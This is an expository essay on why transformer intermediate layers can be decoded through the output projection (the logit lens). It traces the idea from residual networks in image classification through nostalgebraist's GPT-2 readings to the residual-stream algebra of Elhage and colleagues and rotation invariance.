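# Why the intermediate layers of a transformer can be read through its output projection: the residual stream as a shared basis

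## What is being read, and what "the same basis" means

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts text one small piece at a time. For each piece, it holds a long list of numbers, revises that list dozens of times, and then uses a single matrix to turn the final version into a score for every possible next piece. Since 2020, researchers have also applied this matrix to earlier versions of the list, from the middle of the network, and they often get sensible words, although nobody trained the matrix for that use. The usual explanation is that the architecture keeps every version of the list in one coordinate system, so the matrix can read any of them. That explanation mixes facts about the architecture with guesses about what training does, and we need some vocabulary to separate the two.

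### From a token to a list of scores

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that comes up often in this subject, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. An embedding matrix assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length (1,600 in the largest GPT-2). We call this starting vector h_0.

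The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, 48 in the largest GPT-2. Each block has an attention part, which brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on the vector at each position separately. What matters here is how a block delivers its result. It does not replace the vector; it adds to it:

h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the vector after ℓ blocks, and F_ℓ(h_ℓ) is the output that the next block computes from it (and from the vectors of earlier tokens, which the notation omits). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. In the paper's terms, a block reads the stream by multiplying the vector by the block's input matrices, and writes to the stream by adding its output. The stream itself does no processing. The skip path is the route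 that carries h_ℓ unchanged to the addition that produces h_(ℓ+1).

Unrolling the formula gives the definition that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still use, except that they list the attention and feed-forward outputs as separate terms:

h_ℓ = h_0 + F_0(h_0) + F_1(h_1) + … + F_(ℓ−1)(h_(ℓ−1))

At any depth, then, the stream is the token's embedding plus everything the blocks have written so far. After the last block, number L, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U:

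logits = W_U · norm(h_L)

W_U has one row per vocabulary token. A token's logit is the dot product of its row with the normalised vector: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Among rows of equal length, the one that points most nearly the same way as the vector gets the highest score. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. (Some authors, among them Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the vector as a row with the matrix to its right. Only the look of the formula changes.)

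The two common forms of normalisation are LayerNorm and RMSNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned gain and offset to each entry. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries. Ferrando and colleagues cite Llama 2 as a model that uses RMSNorm. Both forms remove the vector's overall length, so the result depends mostly on its direction.

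Blocks also normalise, and where they do so affects the skip path. In a pre-norm design, each block normalises its own input, so the stream becomes h + F(norm(h)) and the skip path is unchanged. In a post-norm design, the model normalises the sum after each addition, giving norm(h + F(h)), which rescales everything already in the stream. Early transformers were post-norm, but nearly all modern ones are pre-norm. The update formula above describes the pre-norm case, with the block's normalisation included in F_ℓ.

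Models also differ in whether their embeddings are tied. Some, such as GPT-2, use one matrix both to turn tokens into vectors and to turn vectors into token scores. Others learn two separate matrices, as *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) explains. The name "unembedding" is a little misleading in both cases, because W_U scores the *next* token rather than recovering the current one. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has no blocks. Such a model can only multiply the embedding by W_U, and the best it can do is reproduce how often one token follows another, so "Barack" yields "Obama", whereas an exact inverse of the embedding would yield "Barack" again.

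Some current models use *hyper-connections*, which replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones, typically no more than four according to *GHC* (2026). Learned weights control how blocks read from and write to these streams. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability techniques assume one stream and do not apply directly to models with several. Unless otherwise stated, "residual stream" below means the single stream of a pre-norm transformer.

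### Reading the stream early

The logit lens, which nostalgebraist (2020) introduced in *interpreting GPT*, decodes an intermediate vector as if it were the last one, computing W_U · norm(h_ℓ) for some ℓ smaller than L. Since h_L is h_ℓ plus the outputs of the remaining blocks, this is equivalent to setting those outputs to zero, which is how *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) defines the lens. The decoded words can be quite specific. For example, *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Llama-2-13B transliterates the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, pieces of the answer spelled in Latin letters appear at layers 20 to 40, before the Devanagari does.

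It is not obvious why this should work. Training compares the probabilities computed from h_L with the token that really came next, and corrects W_U accordingly. Vectors from the middle of the network never meet W_U in that comparison except as parts of the final sum. *LayerSkip* (2024), a method for stopping a model's computation early to save time, treats this as a defect to repair: it adds a term to the training objective so that the output matrix also learns to decode earlier layers. (A tied matrix does get additional training in its role as embedding table, but that concerns h_0 and not the middle.)

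The lens always produces a word, because any list of 1,600 numbers gives 50,257 scores and one of them will be the highest. Getting a word out of layer 20 is therefore no evidence of anything, but we do need to explain why that word fits the text.

### Coordinates and changes of coordinates

Describing an arrow on graph paper with numbers requires a choice of axes, which is called a basis. With axes along the grid lines, an arrow that goes three squares right and four squares up has coordinates (3, 4). If the axes are turned so that the first one lies along the arrow, the same arrow has coordinates (5, 0). Someone who has the numbers but doesn't know which axes were used can't tell which arrow they describe.

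Suppose a toy model has a two-dimensional stream and a vocabulary of two words. The row of W_U for "cat" is (1, 0) and the row for "rain" is (0, 1). Without normalisation, a stream vector of (3, 1) scores 3 for "cat" and 1 for "rain". Rotating that vector a quarter-turn anticlockwise gives (−1, 3). The rotation loses no information, because it can be reversed, but the scores are now −1 for "cat" and 3 for "rain". These scores are wrong, though nothing about them shows it. Rotating the rows of W_U by the same quarter-turn, to (0, 1) and (−1, 0), restores the scores to 3 and 1.

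*interpreting GPT* raises the same possibility for a full-sized network. A model could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes but have each layer first rotate the vector in some arbitrary way. Its final predictions would be identical, but the logit lens would return nonsense from the middle layers.

Rotating the residual stream matters only if the rotation differs between layers. Applying the same rotation to the embedding, W_U and every other matrix that reads from or writes to the stream changes neither the predictions nor the intermediate readouts, provided the normalisation treats all directions alike. A shared basis therefore means that any given direction in the stream has the same meaning at different layers. A privileged basis, which *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) examines, means that the coordinate axes are special compared with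 other directions, for instance because a few of them carry outlying values.

### Three claims that travel together

In a comment on the original post, a reader asked why "dog" should correspond to, say, dimension 12 in layer after layer, when nothing in the model's training or structure seemed to require it. The author replied, "Because the model has residual connections." This is a good short answer, but it combines claims about addition, meaning and W_U, and only the claim about addition is true by construction.

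Additivity is the claim that the vectors at all layers have the same number of dimensions and can be added to one another, which the update formula guarantees. Many papers offer no other justification for the logit lens. *RomanLens* (2025) reasons that W_U can be applied at all layers because the hidden states all have the same shape, and *Triple Phase Transitions* (2025) makes the same argument from equal dimensionality. Having the same shape does make the multiplication possible, but it gives no reason to expect a meaningful result, since a list of 1,600 house prices would also have the right shape for a model with 1,600-dimensional hidden states.

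The shared-basis claim is that a direction means the same thing from layer to layer, and adding each block's output to the stream does not guarantee this. In the toy model, if the stream is at (3, 1) and the next block writes (−4, 2), the sum is (−1, 3). This is the same quarter-turn that ruined the readout, produced by ordinary addition with the skip path untouched. If the block does this for every vector, and later blocks have learned input matrices that suit the turned version, the network loses nothing. A real block would have to use much of its capacity to do this, but there is some evidence of the operations it would need. Elhage and colleagues report hints that certain neurons and attention heads delete information by reading it from the stream and writing its negative. A block that deletes content along one direction and writes it back along another changes what both directions mean.

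Addition makes keeping the same basis the default, because a block has to write something to change any direction. *interpreting GPT* says that the design "tends to keep things in the same basis across different layers", unless there is a reason to switch. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) credits residual connections with promoting "some consistency" in the directions that encode features. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) makes a stronger claim, that components develop a common understanding of features and their directions because they all operate in one space. They may well do so, but that would be a result of training, and only measurement on trained models can establish it.

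Layers can also share a basis to a greater or lesser degree. Belrose and colleagues use "representational drift" to mean that the same features can be represented differently at different layers, with the differences building up gradually over depth. Their tuned lens tries to undo the drift by applying a learned matrix and offset, one pair per layer, before the usual readout. The later Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), instead applies the average derivative of the final vector with respect to the layer's vector. According to that paper, the plain logit lens "assumes that representations use the same coordinates in all layers".

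Readability is the claim that W_U can extract the content of an intermediate vector as words. It can fail even where the basis is perfectly shared. Suppose the toy stream had a third coordinate for which both rows of W_U have a zero. Blocks could store something there, with the same meaning at every layer, without changing the scores for "cat" and "rain". Large models have something close to this arrangement. Elhage and colleagues found that the main directions of variation in the embedding and unembedding matrices are concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the available dimensions, which leaves most of the stream free for blocks to pass other information along. Some of what models are known to keep there, such as the part of speech of the current word or the number of characters in a line of text, need not point towards any particular next word. *PatchLens* (2026) therefore warns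 that information the model relies on later may never show up as a top-ranked token.

The readout can also mislead because it is taken before the later blocks have written to the residual stream. If we again ignore normalisation, W_U can move inside the sum, as Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii observe in their course notes (2024, *Formulation*), so the final logits are W_U · h_ℓ plus W_U times everything the later blocks write. The intermediate readout is therefore one term of the final logits, but it can differ greatly from the total, as 40 differs from 3 when the other terms add up to −37. Belrose and colleagues point out that a network may come to rely on the average output of its later blocks as a constant correction. The logit lens omits that correction, so its readings will then be off by a fixed amount even though every direction keeps its meaning.

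A failed readout does not refute a shared basis, and papers interpret such failures differently. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) summarises the account behind the tuned lens as one of a rotated basis in the middle layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes intermediate features that may operate in different subspaces from the final ones. This could be true without any rotation, if the middle layers use directions to which W_U hardly responds. A successful readout is also limited evidence, because it supports a common meaning only for the directions that W_U picks up. That is enough for some purposes. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) prefers the plain logit lens to the tuned one because it studies how close the stream at each layer is to a state from which W_U can read the answer directly.

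## From image networks to the first readings of GPT-2, 2015 to 2020

Researchers introduced skip paths to solve a training problem in image classifiers, not to read the middle layers. But the papers on those classifiers include an argument for why each block's output should be in a form the final classifier can use, and a small experiment that applied that classifier to earlier blocks. When nostalgebraist tried the same thing on GPT-2 in August 2020, the explanation combined a point about skip paths with a new but weaker argument about weight decay.

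### Networks that got worse with depth

Before 2015, a typical image classifier was a plain stack of layers, each of which replaced the previous layer's output with new numbers computed from it. Adding layers improved accuracy up to a point and then reduced it. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained plain networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, and got a higher error with 56 layers than with 20, even on the training images. Overfitting can't explain this, because an overfitted network does well on the images it has memorised. A 56-layer network could match the 20-layer one by copying its 20 layers and having the other 36 pass their input on unchanged, but training failed to find a network that good.

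Kaiming He and colleagues designed networks whose layers pass their input on by default. To compute a function H(x), a block of a few layers computes only the difference, H(x) − x, and a skip path adds x back. If the block's weights are zero, it copies its input. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, going from 18 to 34 layers raised a plain network's error from 27.94% to 28.54% but lowered a residual network's error from 27.88% to 25.03%. Residual networks (ResNets) soon reached 152 layers. Their layers generally had weaker outputs than those of plain networks, and the outputs were weaker still in deeper ResNets.

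In the 2015 design, each addition was followed by a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so values on the skip path could still be changed between blocks. Three months later, in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) moved the ReLU inside the block and placed both it and the normalisation before the weights. This gave the update formula that pre-norm transformers use, which they unrolled into the same running sum. They were interested in the derivative of that sum, which shows that part of the training signal reaches an early layer directly along the skip path. In a plain network, the whole signal has to pass back through the product of all the later weight matrices, which can shrink it to nothing.

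He and colleagues also tested operations on the skip path. Their baseline, a 110-layer ResNet, had an error of 6.61% on CIFAR-10. Halving both the skip path and the block's output raised the error to 12.35%. Putting a 1×1 convolution on every skip path raised it to 12.22%. This convolution is a learned matrix that mixes the numbers at each image position, so it could have rotated the vector at every block. It could also have learned to leave the vector unchanged, so the modified network could represent everything the original could. Because its error was higher on the training images as well, they attributed the result to the difficulty of optimisation. Allowing the skip path to change coordinates freely at every block therefore made these networks harder to train. This is a good reason to keep the skip path free of such operations, but the experiment doesn't show whether the blocks themselves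 rotate the coordinates when they write to an unmodified skip path.

Unlike a transformer, which is a single stage from end to end, a ResNet runs in several stages. Between stages, the image grid shrinks, the number of values at each position grows, and the skip path has to change size too, so coordinates can persist only within a stage.

### Deleting and shuffling blocks

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, removed blocks from trained networks without retraining them. Removing one of the 54 blocks in a 110-layer ResNet made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10, except at the few blocks where the stage changes. Removing any one layer from VGG, a plain network with 15 layers, reduced its accuracy to chance. With ten blocks removed, the ResNet's error was still only about 20%. They then swapped randomly chosen pairs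 of blocks of the same size, and the error rose smoothly as the order became more scrambled.

The VGG result is what we should expect if coordinates don't persist across layers. In a plain network, training settles the order of the numbers in a layer's output arbitrarily. If we shuffle them and shuffle the next layer's weights to match, the network computes the same thing. Removing a layer therefore gives the next one numbers in an order that its weights don't fit. The ResNet result suggests that nearby blocks read the same directions for the same purposes, though part of the result has a simpler explanation. If each block changes the vector only slightly, deleting one leaves the next with nearly its usual input, even if coordinates don't persist over many blocks. The swaps are harder to explain this way, because they can move a block far from its original place.

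Veit and colleagues themselves drew a different conclusion, likening the network to an ensemble of many smaller networks whose answers are combined. A signal can go through or around each block, so n blocks give 2^n paths from input to output. The team found that most of the training signal in the 110-layer network came through paths only 10 to 34 layers deep. The ensemble idea proved popular, and *On residual network depth* (2025) describes several later attempts to formalize it. But each smaller network uses a different subset of the blocks, so a given block receives different inputs in different networks. The ensemble view does not explain how the block works with all of them.

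### Successive estimates of one representation

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) started from that gap in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*. They proposed that all the blocks within a stage work on one description of the image, with the first block making a rough estimate and the later ones refining it. Researchers had usually assumed that each layer of a deep network computes a new and more abstract description. On Greff and colleagues' view, removing a block makes the estimate somewhat less accurate, but the next block still receives an estimate of the same description.

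They called this "preserving feature identity", an early version of the shared-basis claim applied to individual coordinates. Let a_i^k be the value of feature i after block k, and let A_i be the final value it is moving toward in that stage. By their definition, the feature keeps its identity if a_i^k − A_i averages to zero over all images. Subtracting this condition for one block from the condition for the next shows that each block's own output must also average to zero.

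They ran 5,000 images through a 50-layer ResNet and compared each block's output with the final output of its stage. The average difference was close to zero in the first three stages, but the fourth stage, with only three blocks, systematically underestimated its final values. This is a weak test, because two unrelated features with the same average would pass it. The spread of the differences, which is more informative, shrank from block to block within each stage. They also reprinted pictures from earlier work by Chu and colleagues showing one feature across three blocks. After the first block, the nine image patches that activated the feature most were three light sources and six shiny highlights. In later blocks, eight of the nine were highlights. The feature had become more selective but was still recognisably the same.

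Greff and colleagues also reported a language model in which skip paths without gates did badly. The model read words letter by letter, passed them through a few intermediate layers, and fed the result to a recurrent network that predicted the next word. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, was 92.60 with plain intermediate layers and hardly better, at 91.32, with residual layers. It was 79.13 with layers that had learned gates, which can turn the skip path down. Greff and colleagues guessed that language requires some features to be replaced outright, depending on other features. A residual block can do that only by adding the negative of what is already there. GPT-2 has no such gates on its skip paths, and it has to turn one token into a prediction of another.

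### Why a block should write what the classifier can read

None of this explains why the estimates should be in the final classifier's terms. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, supplied an argument. Let ℒ(h) be the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, when the final classifier reads the vector h. The last block turns h_(L−1) into h_L by adding its output. If that output is small, the loss changes by roughly the output's dot product with the slope of the loss:

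ℒ(h_L) ≈ ℒ(h_(L−1)) + F_(L−1)(h_(L−1)) · ∇ℒ(h_(L−1))

The gradient ∇ℒ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The same step applies to ℒ(h_(L−1)), and then to the block before that, until we arrive at some earlier block i:

ℒ(h_L) ≈ ℒ(h_i) + F_i(h_i) · ∇ℒ(h_i) + … + F_(L−1)(h_(L−1)) · ∇ℒ(h_(L−1))

The left side is the loss that training reduces. The first term on the right is the loss we would get if we applied the final classifier directly to h_i, as the logit lens does. Each remaining term belongs to one block, and it is negative, which helps lower the total, when the vector that the block writes points at least partly down the slope of the loss.

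In the toy model with two words, suppose the stream is at (1, 1), so that "cat" and "rain" have equal scores, and the right answer is "cat". Each word has probability 1/2, the loss is 0.693, and the gradient is (−0.5, 0.5). If a block writes (0.2, −0.2), the dot product of its output with the gradient is −0.2, so the formula predicts a loss of 0.493. The true loss at (1.2, 0.8) is 0.513. The prediction gets worse for larger outputs.

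In a language model without the final normalisation, the downhill direction is the correct token's row of W_U minus the average of all the rows, weighted by their current probabilities. In the toy case that is (1, 0) − (0.5, 0.5) = (0.5, −0.5). A block that moves in this direction therefore writes along the directions that W_U reads. Skip paths alone make it easy to keep the same basis from block to block, and this argument gives a reason why training should favour the output's basis.

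The algebra limits this argument. The approximation holds only when a block's output is small. Training lowers only the total loss, so one block can write in a direction that increases the loss if a later block more than makes up for it. A block can also write anything at right angles to the gradient without affecting its own term.

Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the cosine between each block's output and the gradient in four kinds of ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. A cosine of −1 would mean that the output pointed straight downhill, and 0 that it was at a right angle to the gradient. The cosine was negative for every block, and more strongly so for later blocks. For the last block of the 110-layer network it was about −0.1. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries, the number in that stage, would typically have a cosine of only about 0.016 in size, so the downhill tendency was well beyond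 chance. Even so, only about 1% of the output's squared length lay along the gradient, and the rest served some other purpose or none.

The size of the updates varied with depth. In two of the four architectures, which had no learned convolutions between stages, the first block wrote a vector up to twice as long as the one it received. Deleting that block ruined the network's performance, while deleting most later ones had little effect. The authors concluded that the early blocks build a representation and the later ones refine it. The Taylor argument concerns refinement, so it explains little about a first block that makes such a large change.

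Two of their other experiments bear on whether the blocks share coordinates. In the first, they attached the classifier after each block of the last stage, the only stage whose vectors were the right size for it, and accuracy rose very gradually with each block. This method was named the logit lens three years later. In the second, they ran the last block of a trained network 20 extra times on its own output, and had to scale each output down to keep the values from exploding. With scaling, training loss fell from 0.0012 to 0.001, and accuracy on the 51 test images closest to the decision boundary rose from 43% to 53%, although overall test loss went up. The block could make these improvements only because it reads and writes in compatible coordinates.

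### A new readout for each layer, or the old one for all

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, avoided the question of coordinates by training a separate linear classifier on each layer's output, leaving the network unchanged. On a 50-layer ResNet with 1,000 image categories, the error of these probes fell almost steadily with depth, from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. They saw a similar trend in Inception v3, which is not built from residual blocks.

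A probe learns its own weights for each layer, so it adapts to whatever coordinates that layer uses. In the toy model, rotating the stream by a quarter-turn ruins W_U's scores, but a new probe learns the rotated rows and scores as well as before. Probes can therefore show that a linear readout of the answer exists, but not that the final classifier would be that readout. Applying the final classifier without any training is a much stricter test.

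In *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (January 2020), Kao, Wu and colleagues brought the stricter test to language models. BERT is a Google model that learns by filling in missing words, and its output layer is a small network with one hidden layer that turns the final vectors into tokens. They gave the model complete sentences, applied this output layer to every earlier layer, and counted how many of the input words it recovered. In most of the models they tested, it recovered more than 80% of the words from the intermediate layers. They also tested ALBERT, a variant that uses one set of weights for all its layers. When they extended its large version to 50 layers without further training, the output layer still recovered about 80% of the words.

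ALBERT uses the same weights at every layer, which leaves little room for the coordinate system to change with depth. Ordinary BERT has separate weights for each layer, and the paper questioned whether skip connections alone could explain why its layers are readable. BERT-base and BERT-large both have skip connections and layer normalisation, yet BERT-large's earlier layers were far less readable than BERT-base's. The doubt is reasonable, because the two models share a design, so size or training must also affect readability.

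Reading BERT in this way is also easier than reading GPT-2. When a word isn't masked, the correct output is the word itself, so a vector that hardly changes through the network decodes correctly at every layer. GPT-2 has to turn the vector for one token into a prediction of the next.

### GPT-2 through its own output matrix

In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist ran the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 blocks and 1.558 billion parameters, on part of the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. For each token, nostalgebraist took the vector after each block, applied layer normalisation without its learned entry-by-entry adjustment, multiplied the result by the transpose of the embedding matrix W (also GPT-2's unembedding), and turned the scores into probabilities. Nostalgebraist then printed the most probable token at every second block in a grid, with the text along the bottom and the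 blocks stacked above it.

The earliest blocks sometimes gave nonsense. Later blocks gave what nostalgebraist called "shallow guesses", words of the right part of speech or register, and then better guesses, though some texts skipped a phase. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the readout at a middle layer was "oreceptor", as in "autoreceptor", before it became the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the readout was "million" for a while and ended as a comma, when the real next word was "billion". The wrong guesses are better evidence of a shared basis than the right ones, because a readout in arbitrary coordinates would not be expected to produce a number word after a number.

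The top guess is only one word out of 50,257, so nostalgebraist also tracked how the model's final top guess ranked at each block. By the middle of the network, it was usually near the top. Another plot showed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how poorly each block's probability distribution approximates the final one. For each word, it multiplies the final probability by the logarithm of the ratio between the final probability and the block's probability, then sums the results. The divergence is zero when the distributions match, and after the first block it fell fairly smoothly towards zero.

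Copying an unusual word gave a different result. One prompt explained what people sometimes mean by "plasma", then began a parallel sentence that stopped just before the word would recur. Simply continuing the repetition would give the answer, because the preceding words were an exact copy of earlier ones. GPT-2 did predict "plasma", but the word reached the top of the readout only in the last few blocks. The information must already have been somewhere in the network, at this position or the earlier one, in a form that W did not turn into the word "plasma". In another test, on repeating text, the pattern showed only in the upper half of the network, even after several repetitions.

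### The explanation from residual connections and weight decay

If a model that rotates its vectors at every layer can match GPT-2's predictions, there must be some reason why real models end up with the readable arrangement instead, and *interpreting GPT* suggests two possible reasons.

The first is that every connection in a transformer has the form x + f(x), so copying is easy to learn and the vector tends to stay in the same basis. Easy copying was also He and colleagues' original reason for building residual networks.

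The second is weight decay, a common technique that pulls every weight slightly towards zero during training. It is almost the same as adding the sum of the squared weights to the loss, which penalizes one large value more than several small ones with the same total. If a change of size 1 adds a penalty of 1, four changes of size 1/4 add 4 × 1/16, or 1/4 in total. On this reasoning, the model should spread a computation over as many layers as it can, changing the vector a little at a time. That would account for the smooth progress in the plots.

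The arithmetic is right, but weight decay penalises weights rather than changes to the vector, and a block's output depends on products of weights. The feed-forward part of a block multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. If each matrix is reduced to a single positive number, a and b, and the input is 1, the update has size a × b. The smallest penalty for an update of size s comes from setting both numbers to √s, which gives a² + b² = 2s. Four updates of size s/4 have a penalty of 2s/4 each, or 2s altogether, so splitting the update doesn't reduce the penalty. The same is true of full matrices, where an update of size s has a penalty of at least 2s for an input of length 1. If weight decay also applies to a third multiplier, such as the gain in the block's normalisation, one large update has a smaller penalty than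 several small ones. Splitting reduces the penalty only for weights that are added directly to the vector, such as a fixed offset at the end of a block.

Even if weight decay did spread the computation across the blocks, small changes in each block wouldn't guarantee a shared basis. The basis could rotate by 90 degrees over 48 blocks with a turn of less than two degrees in each.

Gai and Zhang (2021), in *Deep Residual Networks Learn the Geodesic Curve in the Wasserstein Space*, came close to testing the idea on image classifiers. They followed each image's vector through the network and measured how straight its path was, on the theory that weight decay pushes residual networks towards the shortest path from input to output. They prove an upper bound on the sum of the squared step lengths in terms of the squared weights, provided that the weights and the vectors stay within fixed bounds.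 The bound implies that small weights force small steps, but not that many small steps incur a lower weight decay penalty than one large step.

The experiment varied the strength of weight decay and computed a straightness score. The score sets every step to length 1 and divides the number of steps by the distance between the two ends of the track, so a straight line scores 1. On handwritten digits, a ResNet with five blocks scored 1.12. On CIFAR images, the score fell only with fairly strong weight decay, to about 2.2 for ResNets with ten blocks and about 6.1 for the same networks without skip paths. Ten steps at right angles to one another would score 3.2, so the ResNets' steps had some direction in common, while the plain networks' tracks doubled back on themselves.

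This supports a link between weight decay and direction, but not the claim about even spreading, because the score leaves out the length of each step. Gai and Zhang had a good reason to leave it out, since a track with one enormous step would otherwise look straight, but nostalgebraist argues that weight decay should prevent such a step.

Small steps have other possible causes. The ResNets in He and colleagues' 2015 comparison all had the same weight decay, and the deeper ones still changed the signal less at each layer, so depth alone may be enough. *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks* (2020) describes a mechanism that needs no weight decay. When each block normalises its input, its output has a variance of about 1, however large the running sum is. The variance of the sum after ℓ blocks is about ℓ, so later blocks make smaller relative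 changes because they add the same amount to a larger total. Pre-norm transformers also normalise each block's input, so something similar could happen in them, although training can change the size of a block's output. Of the two candidates in the 2020 explanation, residual connections have much better support than weight decay.

### The input that vanished

Nostalgebraist thought that the two parts together would have made the whole result unsurprising if not for one observation. Before the first block, the readout was almost entirely the input token. After that block, the distribution was already closer to the final prediction than to the input, and the early layers almost never decoded to the input token. If the model changed its vector little by little, the early layers should have mostly decoded to the input token and the late layers to the output, with a gradual shift in between.

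One idea in *interpreting GPT* was that the model keeps the input in a different form. Instead of "plasma", the vector would hold something like "the kind of word that follows plasma". Nostalgebraist doubted this because GPT-2's blocks don't share weights, so each would have to learn the translation separately. If the idea were right, the early readouts should also look like guesses made from the current word alone. Some did, but others were oddities like "Garland".

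KL divergence is not a distance. It gives different values in the two directions, and a large drop at one block doesn't mean that the vector has moved far. Readers suggested measuring from the input instead of the output, and nostalgebraist plotted this divergence in an addendum, along with the rank of the input token at every later layer. There was still a jump after the first block, but a far smaller one. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257 tokens, where a rank of 1,000 is within the top 2%. "Plasma" kept a remarkably high rank at its first appearance. Three commas in the same passage were preserved to very different degrees, so preservation can't depend on the token alone. Nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare or surprising words for later copying, but noted as a counterexample that "G" and "PT", the pieces of "GPT", were not well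 preserved at their first appearance.

The puzzle arises partly from expecting the first block to behave like the others. In some of Jastrzębski and colleagues' image networks, the first block also rewrote the vector while the later ones made small changes. Their gradient argument also suggests why GPT-2 might change the vector quickly. GPT-2 uses W for both the embedding and the output projection, so the initial vector gives the current token a very high score, even though that token is rarely the next one. From there, lowering that score is the steepest way to reduce the loss. The argument doesn't require the first block to make this correction, but the error is most obvious there. A reader made the related point that the embedding can predict only from a single word, while the first block brings in hundreds of words of context, so a large improvement at that point is natural.

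Neither consideration settles where the input goes. Another reader proposed training a linear model, in the manner of Alain and Bengio, to recover the input token from each layer and see whether GPT-2 stores it in directions that barely affect the output of W. Nostalgebraist doubted that such directions exist, because fitting 50,000 tokens into 1,600 dimensions should leave none to spare, and a network can in any case use far more than 1,600 nearly perpendicular directions. A year later, Elhage and colleagues found that embedding and unembedding matrices interact mainly with a small part of the stream, which favours the reader's proposal.

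Chris Krapu, the reader who asked why "dog" should stay at dimension 12, saw no reason for it in either the training or the structure of the model. Nostalgebraist's one-line reply about residual connections gives the structural reason. The skip path carries the twelfth number of one layer to the twelfth place of the next, where it stays until a block overwrites it. The better answer about training was already in print, in the 2017 argument that blocks lower the loss by writing along directions the final classifier reads.

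## What addition guarantees and what it does not, 2021 to 2024

In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues expressed the informal point about residual connections in algebra, which lets us work out how much of the explanation follows from the architecture alone. Addition makes a sudden change of coordinates difficult but not impossible. It also creates a constant pressure during training for blocks to write along directions that W_U reads. Whether and how blocks change coordinates depends on the trained model.

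### Linear reads and writes

Elhage and colleagues wanted to use the weights of small transformers to work out what the models do. They mostly studied models with at most two blocks and no feed-forward networks. They started from the fact that each part of a block reads its input through a matrix W_I and writes its output through a matrix W_O. Both steps are linear, though the processing between them may be nonlinear.

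Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term by the matrix and adding the products. The stream is the sum of the embedding and all earlier outputs, so what a later block reads from it is also a sum, with one term for the embedding and one for each earlier output. Suppose a neuron in block 2 writes the vector w, scaled by its activation a, and a neuron in block 20 reads the stream through a dot product with the vector r. The early neuron's direct contribution to the late one is a × (r · w), and the blocks in between can't change that term. Elhage and colleagues call products such as W_I W_O, a later layer's input weights times an earlier layer's output weights, "virtual weights", because they connect distant layers the way ordinary weights connect neighbouring ones.

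The output projection W_U reads the residual stream the same way any block does, so Ferrando and colleagues write the logits as a sum with one term for each attention head, each feed-forward network and the embedding. In a network without skip connections, a layer's output can reach a distant layer only through the nonlinear functions in between, so no such sum exists.

Normalisation complicates this picture less than one might expect. Subtracting the mean is a fixed linear operation, and the learned gain and offset can be absorbed into the neighbouring matrices. The remaining step is division by a single number that varies from token to token. This scales every piece of the sum equally, so the proportion between the pieces does not change.

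The two-block models supplied an example of one block reading what another had written. Some attention heads in the second block were induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. If "Ralph Vaughan" came earlier in the text and the current token is "Ralph", an induction head predicts "Vaughan". To find the right place, it needs the vector at "Vaughan" to record that the previous token was "Ralph". A head in the first block writes that record, by looking one token back and copying what it finds. The scheme works only if the directions that the first head writes are ones that the second head reads, and the virtual weights between the two heads show that they are. (A software bug distorted the original chart of these products. The corrected chart keeps this connection and adds some others.)

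So separately parameterised blocks can learn a common code. But this code only has to work for the two heads that use it, and W_U need not be able to read it. If the record at "Vaughan" also raised the logit for "Ralph", the model would tend to predict "Ralph" again straight after "Vaughan".

### The same rotation everywhere

Because every read and write goes through a matrix, the choice of axes for the stream as a whole is arbitrary. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved this in *SliceGPT*. Let R be a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. It preserves lengths and angles, and its transpose Rᵀ undoes it. Suppose we replace every stream vector h with Rh by multiplying the embeddings and all output matrices by R, then change each input matrix W_I to W_I Rᵀ and W_U to W_U Rᵀ. A block now computes W_I RᵀRh, which equals W_I h, so each neuron receives the same input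 as before. RMSNorm still divides by the same amount, because Rh is as long as h. The logits are therefore unchanged, as is the logit lens at every layer.

LayerNorm singles out one direction when it subtracts the mean. Ashkboos and colleagues work around this by moving the subtraction into the preceding output matrices and the gain into the following input matrices, which leaves plain RMSNorm.

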